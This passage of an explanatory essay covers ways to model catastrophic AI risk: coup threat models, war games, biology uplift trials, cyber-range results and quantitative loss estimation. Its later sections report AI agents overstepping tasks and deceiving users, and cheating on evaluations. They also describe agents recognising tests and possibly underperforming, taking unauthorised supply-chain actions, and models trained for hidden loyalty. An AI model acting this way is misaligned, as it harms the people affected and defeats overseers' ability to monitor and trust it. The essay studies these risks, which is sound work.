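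Watching for these signs would not reveal every version of the harm. Rose Hadshar, one of the three who proposed the coup threat model, also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Hadshar, describes something close to gradual disempowerment, in which elections, laws and strikes continue to exist but no longer restrain a small elite. The mechanism is largely the same as in the coup, but without the sudden seizure of power. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says it is unclear whether sudden power grabs or gradual changes matter more, and that many proposed remedies help with only one. For example, requiring military AI to obey the law would do little to help voters who had lost their economic importance.

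### Objections to the coup threat model

AI might also strengthen the opponents of a coup, but Davidson argues that they would not benefit equally. An opposition party could use AI to analyse the president's strategy, but it could not install its own software on the army's robots, and its AI would have no legal authority to issue permits or arrest anyone. This argument is convincing once the government has automated its forces, but less so before then, when legislators, judges and officers could use AI to notice a plot and stop it. 80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay spread out, including competition between AI companies and better tools for transparency. Most people who hold power today would lose from somebody else's coup, so they have a motive to prevent one.

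Filan raises the case of arms manufacturers, which have supplied armies with devastating weapons but, as far as Davidson knows, have never used them to take over a country. Davidson gives two reasons. Soldiers had to operate the weapons, and they were loyal to the law. Several companies also supplied the weapons, so those companies would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, but the second would remain unless one or very few companies led the field and their AI designed most of the weapons.

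Davidson concedes that a company coup might still be too hard. An automated military would probably consist of hundreds of different AI systems that control different equipment. The company's model would have to help design these systems to secretly obey the company, while contractors and military security staff looked for that kind of sabotage. Someone could also discover the sabotage years later by inventing a better test and running it on an old copy of the model. These difficulties make a company coup less plausible, but they apply much less to a coup by a head of state, who has nothing to hide.

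A plotter might also fear the AI. Filan argues that if a company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the company, its leaders should worry that the model is hiding other goals from them. Even a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI might put off a rich executive with a comfortable life. Davidson answers that companies may deploy their models widely despite such a risk, and that training a model to be secretly loyal might not add much to that risk. But he accepts that a plotter would need to get the AI into the military faster than rivals, and that a leader who feared the AI would hesitate to do so.

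Fear that the AI would take power for itself may prevent some coups, but the same risk would make a coup by someone less cautious more dangerous. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts one has to trust AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to control it, so the AI could very easily take power for itself.

Others doubt that AI will replace soldiers. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds because businesses operate under favourable institutions, which may be missing in war, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict have frustrated ambitious plans for military automation since the Cold War. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, but better models alone do not create those institutions. The objection seems strongest for a coup that turns into a civil war. Conditions in an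 unopposed coup would be closer to those of a business than a battlefield, because it would take place in a capital city that the plotters already governed, with good maps, working cameras and few armed opponents.

People may also decide to keep the protection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries could each insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of military systems. It notes that human control has helped avert nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. The paper also suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to allow this kind of disobedience, people should ask whether to build it at all.

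### Too few watchers, too few weapon-makers

Mass surveillance has also needed many willing people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and about 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, and it still could not listen to everyone. If each person spent half an hour a day on the phone, with two people on each call, listening to each day's 4 million hours of calls would take 500,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

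AI can transcribe and search speech, so the number of calls that can be monitored no longer depends on the number of human listeners. At an illustrative price of ten cents an hour, monitoring every call would cost about $146 million a year. Video is similar. Bales notes that facial recognition makes cameras useful on a scale that was impossible when people had to watch the footage, and that governments have used surveillance to identify protesters.

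People would still have to check the calls that the system flags. If the average call lasts six minutes, there are 40 million calls a day, and a system that wrongly flags one in 1,000 produces 40,000 false alarms a day. If each takes an officer an hour to check, the state needs 5,000 officers. That is a hundredth of the number needed to listen to every call, but those officers could still leak information or refuse to do the work. The threat model would be wrong, or at least premature, if false alarms stayed so common that checking them took as many people as the old methods. An early sign that it was right would be an agency monitoring far more people without hiring more staff.

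Martin describes how a surveillance state could develop without a would-be dictator. In this scenario, governments introduce surveillance that they need to stop people misusing dangerous AI, then extend it to other purposes. Martin rates the plausibility of permanent global totalitarianism as low overall, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, applies similar reasoning to weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Few people have been able to build one, few have wanted to, and hardly anyone has had both the ability and the desire. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people have the necessary skills and that one person in a million wants to cause mass death. If skill and desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If AI gave 30 million people the same skills, and the share who want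 to cause mass death stayed the same, the expected number would be 30.

Skill and desire may well be related. Years of scientific training could put off people who want to kill, or reveal them to colleagues. In that case, fewer people have had both the skill and the desire than the multiplication implies, and AI would remove more protection. But malicious groups can recruit experts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained scientists, failed in its attempts at biological weapons but killed more than a dozen people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Experiments can partly test whether AI enables more people to carry out such attacks.

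Lack of motive is a much stronger protection against these weapons than against coups. Davidson points out that few people want everyone to die, while very many want more power. Some of those who want power will also control powerful AI as part of their normal jobs. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the more important risk, but has not compared the two in depth.

### How much detail a scenario needs

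The imaginary radioactive attack in Atlanta has the right amount of detail for its purpose. It comes from the 2024 *data call*, the US terrorism insurance programme's yearly request for figures from insurers. Carpenter and colleagues report that the form specifies the contaminated area and which of the injured workers' costs to count.

The attack takes place on 19 September 2023, a date that had already passed when insurers received the form. An insurer can therefore look up which buildings and employers it covered that day and add up what it would have owed. The total also depends on the hour, because offices are full at eleven on a Tuesday morning. An attack at three on a Sunday morning would do similar damage to the buildings but lead to far fewer claims from workers.

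The scenario leaves out who the attackers are, how they got their materials, and why nobody stopped them. An insurer can estimate its losses if the attack happens without knowing any of this. Someone estimating how likely the attack is, or looking for ways to prevent it, would need these details but not the street address. Analysts can test whether a detail is needed by asking whether changing it would change the answer to their question. In the Norland scenario, it matters a great deal whether the robots can operate for a month without human mechanics, but the president's name and the number of seats in parliament can be left out.

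Carpenter and colleagues want AI scenarios to be "thick", meaning detailed about the causes of a harm and what could have reduced it. Other people can then check each step. In a coup scenario involving robots, for example, an engineer can say whether the robots could operate without mechanics, and a lawyer can say whether the courts could block their purchase, even if neither has an opinion on coups. Carpenter and colleagues would keep the people who write the scenarios separate from the underwriters who estimate probabilities and losses, so that writers do not assess their own scenarios.

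Some detail is dangerous to publish. Describing the method in a scenario about a biological attack would make the scenario easier to assess, but also more useful to an attacker. Analysts can limit the published version to the actors, the obstacles they face and the points at which somebody could stop them, and share anything more specific only with people who have security clearance.

### War games

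When one person writes a scenario, they decide what everyone in it does, and they may make the plotters' opponents slower to react than they would really be. In a war game, different people play each side and try to win, and umpires decide the results of their moves. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run such games for American officials during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of those things, so a war game can bring up events that a lone scenario writer would not have imagined.

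In 2002 the US military held a large exercise called Millennium Challenge, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded an imaginary enemy in the Persian Gulf. The American side expected to intercept his electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then attacked without warning, and the umpires ruled that he had sunk 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do from then on, and he gave up his command in protest. The surprise attack gave the planners a valuable scenario they had not written themselves, while the rest of the exercise mostly tested what they already believed.

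People now use the same method for AI. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that began at the University of Cambridge, players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. The think tank RAND asked teams of researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Only some of the teams had a language model to help them, so the game was also an experiment.

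In a game based on the coup threat model, players could act as the president, several generals, a chief justice, the head of an AI company and a union leader. The president's player would have to automate the army without alarming the others, who would look for a moment to refuse. If the generals' players kept stopping the coup by declining to sign a procurement contract, the analysts would have found a protection that their threat model had left out. If the players never noticed anything worth refusing, the analysts would have a reason to write down the early signs in advance.

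The game's results depend heavily on its rules. Umpires have to decide whether a robot army works, and if the organisers assume it does, the game provides no evidence about whether it would. Players also take risks they would avoid if they could really go to prison. So three coups in ten games would not mean the chance of a real coup is 30%.

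## Testing the steps before the harm occurs

Experiments can answer some of the questions that umpires in a war game have to settle by judgment, such as whether a novice could carry out a biologist's instructions. Nobody can safely stage a pandemic, but researchers can separately test some of the conditions that would have to be met before a novice could use AI to start one. They can use written questions to test whether AI systems can provide enough information to help, and try to get past the safeguards to see whether the systems would answer. They can also watch volunteers in a laboratory to see whether novices can follow the advice, and audit suppliers to see whether they would sell the materials.

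If one of these steps is necessary but turns out to be impossible, the threat model is wrong, however plausible its other steps are. If the step turns out to be possible, the threat model may still be right, but the other steps still need evidence. Researchers therefore learn most from testing the step they are least sure about. For example, if a model already outscores virologists on written exams, researchers could learn much more from a trial in which novices use it while working in a laboratory than from another exam.

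### Uplift and marginal risk

Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 2% of people succeed at a task without AI and 4% succeed with it, the uplift is two percentage points, or a factor of two. A rise from 40% to 80% is also a factor of two, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

*Marginal risk* is the expected harm when an AI system is available minus the expected harm when it is not. Uplift is only one part of it. Suppose groups attempt some kind of attack ten times a decade and succeed 1% of the time, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 per decade. If AI doubles the chance of success and also makes the attack look easier, so that groups attempt it 30 times, the expected number rises to 0.6 and the marginal risk is 0.5 successful attacks per decade. An uplift study would measure the doubling but not the extra attempts. If defenders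 also used AI and stopped three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded, the expected number would fall to 0.15 and the marginal risk to 0.05.

The answer also depends on what people would use without the system. A company that compares its new model with a competitor's may correctly conclude that the release adds little risk. But ten successive releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% raise it about sixfold, and no single company would have found a large increase. California's SB 53 avoids some of this problem because its exemption does not cover information available only from another company's general-purpose model.

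### What a good uplift study needs

An uplift study needs a control group without AI. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, since volunteers who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more skilled. The task should be as close as possible to the step in the threat model, so if that step involves a novice working in a laboratory, a multiple-choice test is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

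The study also needs enough participants. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about four successes without AI and about eight with it, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Hard tasks make this problem worse because almost everyone fails them.

Finally, the tests should use current models. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a laboratory trial can take months to run and more months to analyse, and by then AI companies have released better models.

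### From written plans to the laboratory

The early studies tested planning. In a RAND exercise that Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported in 2024, 12 main teams planned a biological attack, with up to 80 hours per member over seven weeks. Eight teams could use one of two language models, and four had only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. But with only 12 teams, the exercise could have missed a fairly large effect, and its models date from 2023.

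OpenAI soon published a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

By 2025, a trial by the AI developer Anthropic showed a much larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each group had only about ten people. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards.

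All three studies graded what people wrote. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which tested 153 novices on hands-on work. According to the paper, earlier studies of such work were rare, and either very small or short. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

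Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore does not show that AI was useless. The 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

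Results on the smaller steps suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, but many of these leads come from the same people, so they are not independent evidence. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined the tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

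The AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little with this kind of work but probably did not transform what they could do. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who could catch a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills. The participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials.

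### Why good plans can end in failed experiments

A written plan with one wrong step out of ten may score 90%, even though one wrong step is often enough to make the experiment produce nothing. For this reason alone, scores on written plans could rise well before laboratory success rates do.

Some of the missing knowledge is also hard to write down. People in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices learn some techniques better by watching someone than by reading instructions.

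Novices are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong. Experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language, and an expert who gets a strange answer knows to question it. In the trial, models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use in one task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Their belief that AI was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

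The trial may underestimate the danger, because people with more practice at using AI might have done better. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Those who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence either way, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

### Simulated company networks

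Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, builds simulated networks called *cyber ranges*, with weaknesses arranged in a chain that the attacker has to follow from start to finish. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. "Cooling Tower" imitates a network with industrial equipment. "Zero Energy" is a better protected company network with no deliberately planted way in.

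| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
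| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten runs are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten runs when AISI reported on it again in May.

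The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of attacks completed. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, so counting only completed attacks would give it the same score as a model that could not complete the first step.

Failed tests also need careful interpretation. When Mythos Preview first failed the Cooling Tower range, it had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the model completed the range a month later.

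AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cybersecurity test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. An attacker who could afford that would not need a high success rate, unless failed attempts alerted the target.

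Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no human or AI defender watched for attacks or responded to them, and a Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no passwords, but according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI accepts that they started from a position of "assumed compromise". The results are therefore better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one.

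Other conditions may have made the test harder. Real companies have employees whom an attacker can trick and old equipment that nobody has updated, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

By the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs give an upper bound of about one in four on GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate. That bound applies only to Zero Energy, so all 12 runs count as a single observation for estimating how many of the world's networks the model could break into. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports less dramatic results from a different test, in which the company gave GPT-6 Astra objectives on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none in the top category.

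Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also expects downloadable models of similar ability during 2027. The test with safeguards off will then be more realistic, because people can remove the safeguards from models they run on their own computers. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

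### Reading precursors

Real events can also test part of a threat model. A *precursor* is a smaller event that includes some of the steps that lead to a larger harm. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. There was no accident, but regulators later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core.

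Regulators can use such estimates even if no core is ever damaged. If a country's reactors had ten precursors a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the expected rate of core damage from them would be about 0.01 a year, or one accident a century. The method works only if inspectors find most of the precursors and can say what else would have had to go wrong to damage the core.

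In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR collected incidents in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such incidents and grades them by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and what it did to hide this. The larger harm in question is a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible for them.

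Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overstepping and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. These are some of the steps of a rogue deployment, but no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR also judges that surviving a determined shutdown effort was well beyond the abilities it had seen in the agents.

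What stopped each incident from becoming worse also matters. METR says that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had applied it. The agents' inability to hide from a monitor is reassuring, but it protects people only when a monitor is running. Future incidents in which agents got past working monitors would be more alarming, even if there were fewer incidents.

The 44 incidents cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing those that looked most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them published by Anthropic, and companies shared two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose, and public descriptions often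 give few details. The grading is also open to question, because Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents within each level of severity and was itself the agent in seven of them.

The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR called on companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious, preferably with independent researchers. Complete logs would give analysts the missing total number of agent runs. If they knew that 44 incidents came from ten million runs, they could compare incident rates between years or companies.

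Researchers can also base an experiment on a precursor. In 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in a routine test, with seven models and 122 runs, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Their actions included a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in a new simulated evaluation. Unlike a collection of incidents, a simulation can give every model the same opportunities to misbehave.

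### From the steps to the whole

A model's score depends partly on how people test it. AISI found that agents appeared more capable when testers let them use more computing power. Scores also stop being useful when models get close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to the research group Epoch AI, but many of the first benchmarks could not show this because both models had nearly perfect scores.

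These problems make models look weaker than they are, or more similar in ability, while cheating can make them look stronger. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Finding the answer in a badly protected file doesn't show that an agent can do the task, though it does show a different ability that may also be worrying.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April, AISI put an agent in a closed environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. An agent that can do this could behave better in a test than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Repeating the test would not solve this, since the agent could do the same each time. Researchers could hide the test better, or train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps,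 but neither method can prove that a model has performed as well as it can.

Even perfect tests of each step would give only a range for the chance of completing them all. Earlier examples showed that multiplying the steps' probabilities can give an answer far too low when the same groups are good at every step. If each of two steps succeeds half of the time, the chance that both succeed can be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how often the successes overlap. With five steps at 90% each, the range is 50% to 90%, and multiplying gives 59%.

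The laboratory trial was designed so that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Jackson and colleagues point out that simple models of cyber risk often miss this kind of dependence between steps, and they discuss models that represent it directly. Testers can avoid some of the guesswork by having the same person or agent do every step in order, as AISI does in its ranges. Hong and colleagues did this only in part, because they separated the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project.

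Some steps cannot be tested safely. In the threat model of an AI-enabled coup, researchers could test whether military AI refuses unlawful orders, whether auditors can find a secret loyalty that someone has deliberately trained into a model, and how long robots keep working without mechanics. They cannot test whether a country's judges, officers and voters would accept the new ruler. Volunteers can act out the decision, but a test realistic enough to make them fear arrest would be dangerous.

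## Estimating the probability and size of imagined events

Analysts can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened if it would result from a combination of common failures. In the early 1970s no large American power reactor had melted down, but engineers had records of pumps that failed to start and valves that stuck. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used such records to estimate how often a meltdown would occur. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

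In a simplified example, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The event tree then has two branches: either the emergency cooling works, or it fails and the core melts. A fault tree gives the chance that it fails. The emergency cooling fails if a valve sticks, which happens 0.5% of the time. It also fails if outside power (10%) and the backup generator (5%) both fail, which adds another 0.5%. The emergency cooling therefore fails about 1% of the time, so broken pipes cause about one meltdown in 100,000 years.

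The real study added up the probabilities of many such sequences and estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. A 1978 review praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted the next year, when American power reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total. At the study's rate, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2%.

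AI risk modelers work in much the same way, but they rarely have failure data for an attacker's steps as good as the data engineers have for valves. They fill the gaps with test results and expert judgment.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
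2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI, mainly from past cases and statistics.
4. Choose benchmarks that show how good an AI system is at the relevant tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that good.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for the yearly loss.

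The four factors multiply, so moderate increases in each can greatly increase the expected loss. If 20 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised every factor by half, the expected loss would be about $51 million a year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying on governments by state hackers. It splits each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. For each step, experts estimate the chance of success for an attacker who has already succeeded at the step before. Multiplying these conditional probabilities accounts for dependence between steps, such as when the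 same groups are good at everything, but only if the experts remember that the attackers who reach the last step are more skilled than average.

The figures for a world without AI come mostly from the years before criminals used it widely. An expert reviewed each set. To test whether a review would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and experts in cybersecurity have more cases to compare with than experts in most areas of AI risk.

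For step four, the team used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. Neither tests whether an AI can trick an employee, which matters a great deal in some of the scenarios.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate AI's effect on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For each of five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts assumed it was the hardest task an AI could reliably do and estimated what attackers could achieve with that AI. Each expert estimated ten factors per task, making 50 estimates in total, and gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier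 tried this on a single factor. Its experts put the chance of success at 25% without AI and at 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve all of Cybench.

The last step uses *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times to show how the results vary. Each run uses only one expert's answers, because experts who expect AI to help a lot at one step tend to expect the same at others. Averaging the experts' answers before multiplying would make the total too low, just as averaging across attackers does when some groups are good at every step.

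### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and much higher still with an AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed, and in others it came mainly from there being more attacks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their data support this advice. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the figure the team had supplied for a world without it. The results were also heavily skewed, with more than three quarters of the simulated losses below the average, so a few very high estimates had a large effect on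 that average.

Human experts were too slow and expensive to use for all nine scenarios. For the rest, the team gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked it for estimates. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps compound, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Most of the nine results therefore rest on a method that produced a very different total in the only scenario where the team could compare it with human experts.

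The benchmark scores are also out of date. No AI finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, until about six months after the team ran its simulations, so the estimates for a more capable AI probably apply better to today's models.

### Modelling the whole system

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and four others, uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to its effects, with probabilities attached. Murray and colleagues use such networks to estimate the loss from one kind of attack, while this one is meant to give the probability that AI-enabled threats as a whole have crossed a line that regulators care about. It includes defences as well as attacks, so an analyst can see how the risk changes if defenders also get better.

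The advantage of a network is that new evidence about one part changes the estimates for the others. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that hospitals' defences are too weak to stop criminals who use AI. Testers then use AI to break into a typical hospital's computer systems. If they had an 80% chance of succeeding against weak defences and a 20% chance against adequate ones, the chance that the defences are too weak rises from 10% to 31%.

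These networks can require a great many probabilities. If ten yes-or-no causes affect one outcome, a full table needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so an analyst can include the effect of attacks on defences or of defences on attacks, but needs a more complicated model to show the two sides reacting to each other over time.

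### Dark speculation

Neither approach is designed to find catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues favour attacks that have been common in the past, which they defend on the grounds that they look only 12 months ahead. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process they call *dark speculation* for events with no precedent. It works in rounds:

1. An insurer, nonprofit or government agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
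2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur per year (λ) and the average loss when it does (ξ).
3. The agency adds the result to the estimates for other imagined and observed catastrophes, publishes it, and begins another story.

The insurers' exercise about a radioactive attack in Atlanta resembles one round of this, except that it asked only for the losses.

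Multiplying an event's estimated annual frequency, λ, by its estimated loss, ξ, gives the expected annual loss, λξ. If an event occurs once in 50 years on average (λ = 0.02) and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. About 98% of years would have no loss and most of the others would have a loss of $50 billion, so no single year would have the average loss.

Carpenter and colleagues use this to calculate what an analyst misses by not speculating. Such an analyst will still hear about some imagined risks by chance. If the analyst notices a share π of them, the estimate will on average be πλξ instead of λξ, and the shortfall is

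λξ − πλξ = (1 − π)λξ

With π at 0.25, the analyst in the example expects a loss of $250 million a year and leaves out $750 million. The shortfalls add up across several kinds of catastrophe. The analyst underestimates how often catastrophes happen, but not necessarily how bad each one is.

This formula compares the analyst with the speculators, and not with the truth. It gives the analyst's real error only if the speculators' own estimate is right on average. Suppose that they still say 0.02 events a year, but the true frequency is something else:

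| True events per year | True expected loss | Speculators' error | Other analyst's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | $2 billion | $1 billion too low | $1.75 billion too low |
| 0.02 | $1 billion | None | $750 million too low |
| 0.005 | $250 million | $750 million too high | None |
| 0.002 | $100 million | $900 million too high | $150 million too high |

The analyst who overlooks three quarters of the risk is closer to the truth whenever the true loss is below $625 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates, but they assume the mistakes average out to zero and that the other analyst cannot have a better estimate than the speculators. The formula therefore shows how much speculation changes an estimate, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how good the underwriters are.

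The process is also designed to cover only sudden losses, so it would miss something like gradual disempowerment. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked through 50 disaster stories may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

### Overanxious estimates

Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if speculation frightens people too much. They use the term *red line event* for a catastrophe with an expected loss so large that a regulator would ban or delay AI. They worry that one exaggerated estimate could be enough to cause such a ban or delay.

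A panicked estimate is most likely to push the average over the red line early on, because the model averages the estimates from successive rounds. Suppose the red line is an expected loss of $10 billion a year and a sensible estimate is $1 billion. If the second round produces a panicked estimate of $50 billion, the average jumps to $25.5 billion and crosses the line. If the same estimate comes in the tenth round, after nine sensible ones, the average is $5.9 billion and stays below the line. An analyst who never speculated might have ignored the frightening story and done better.

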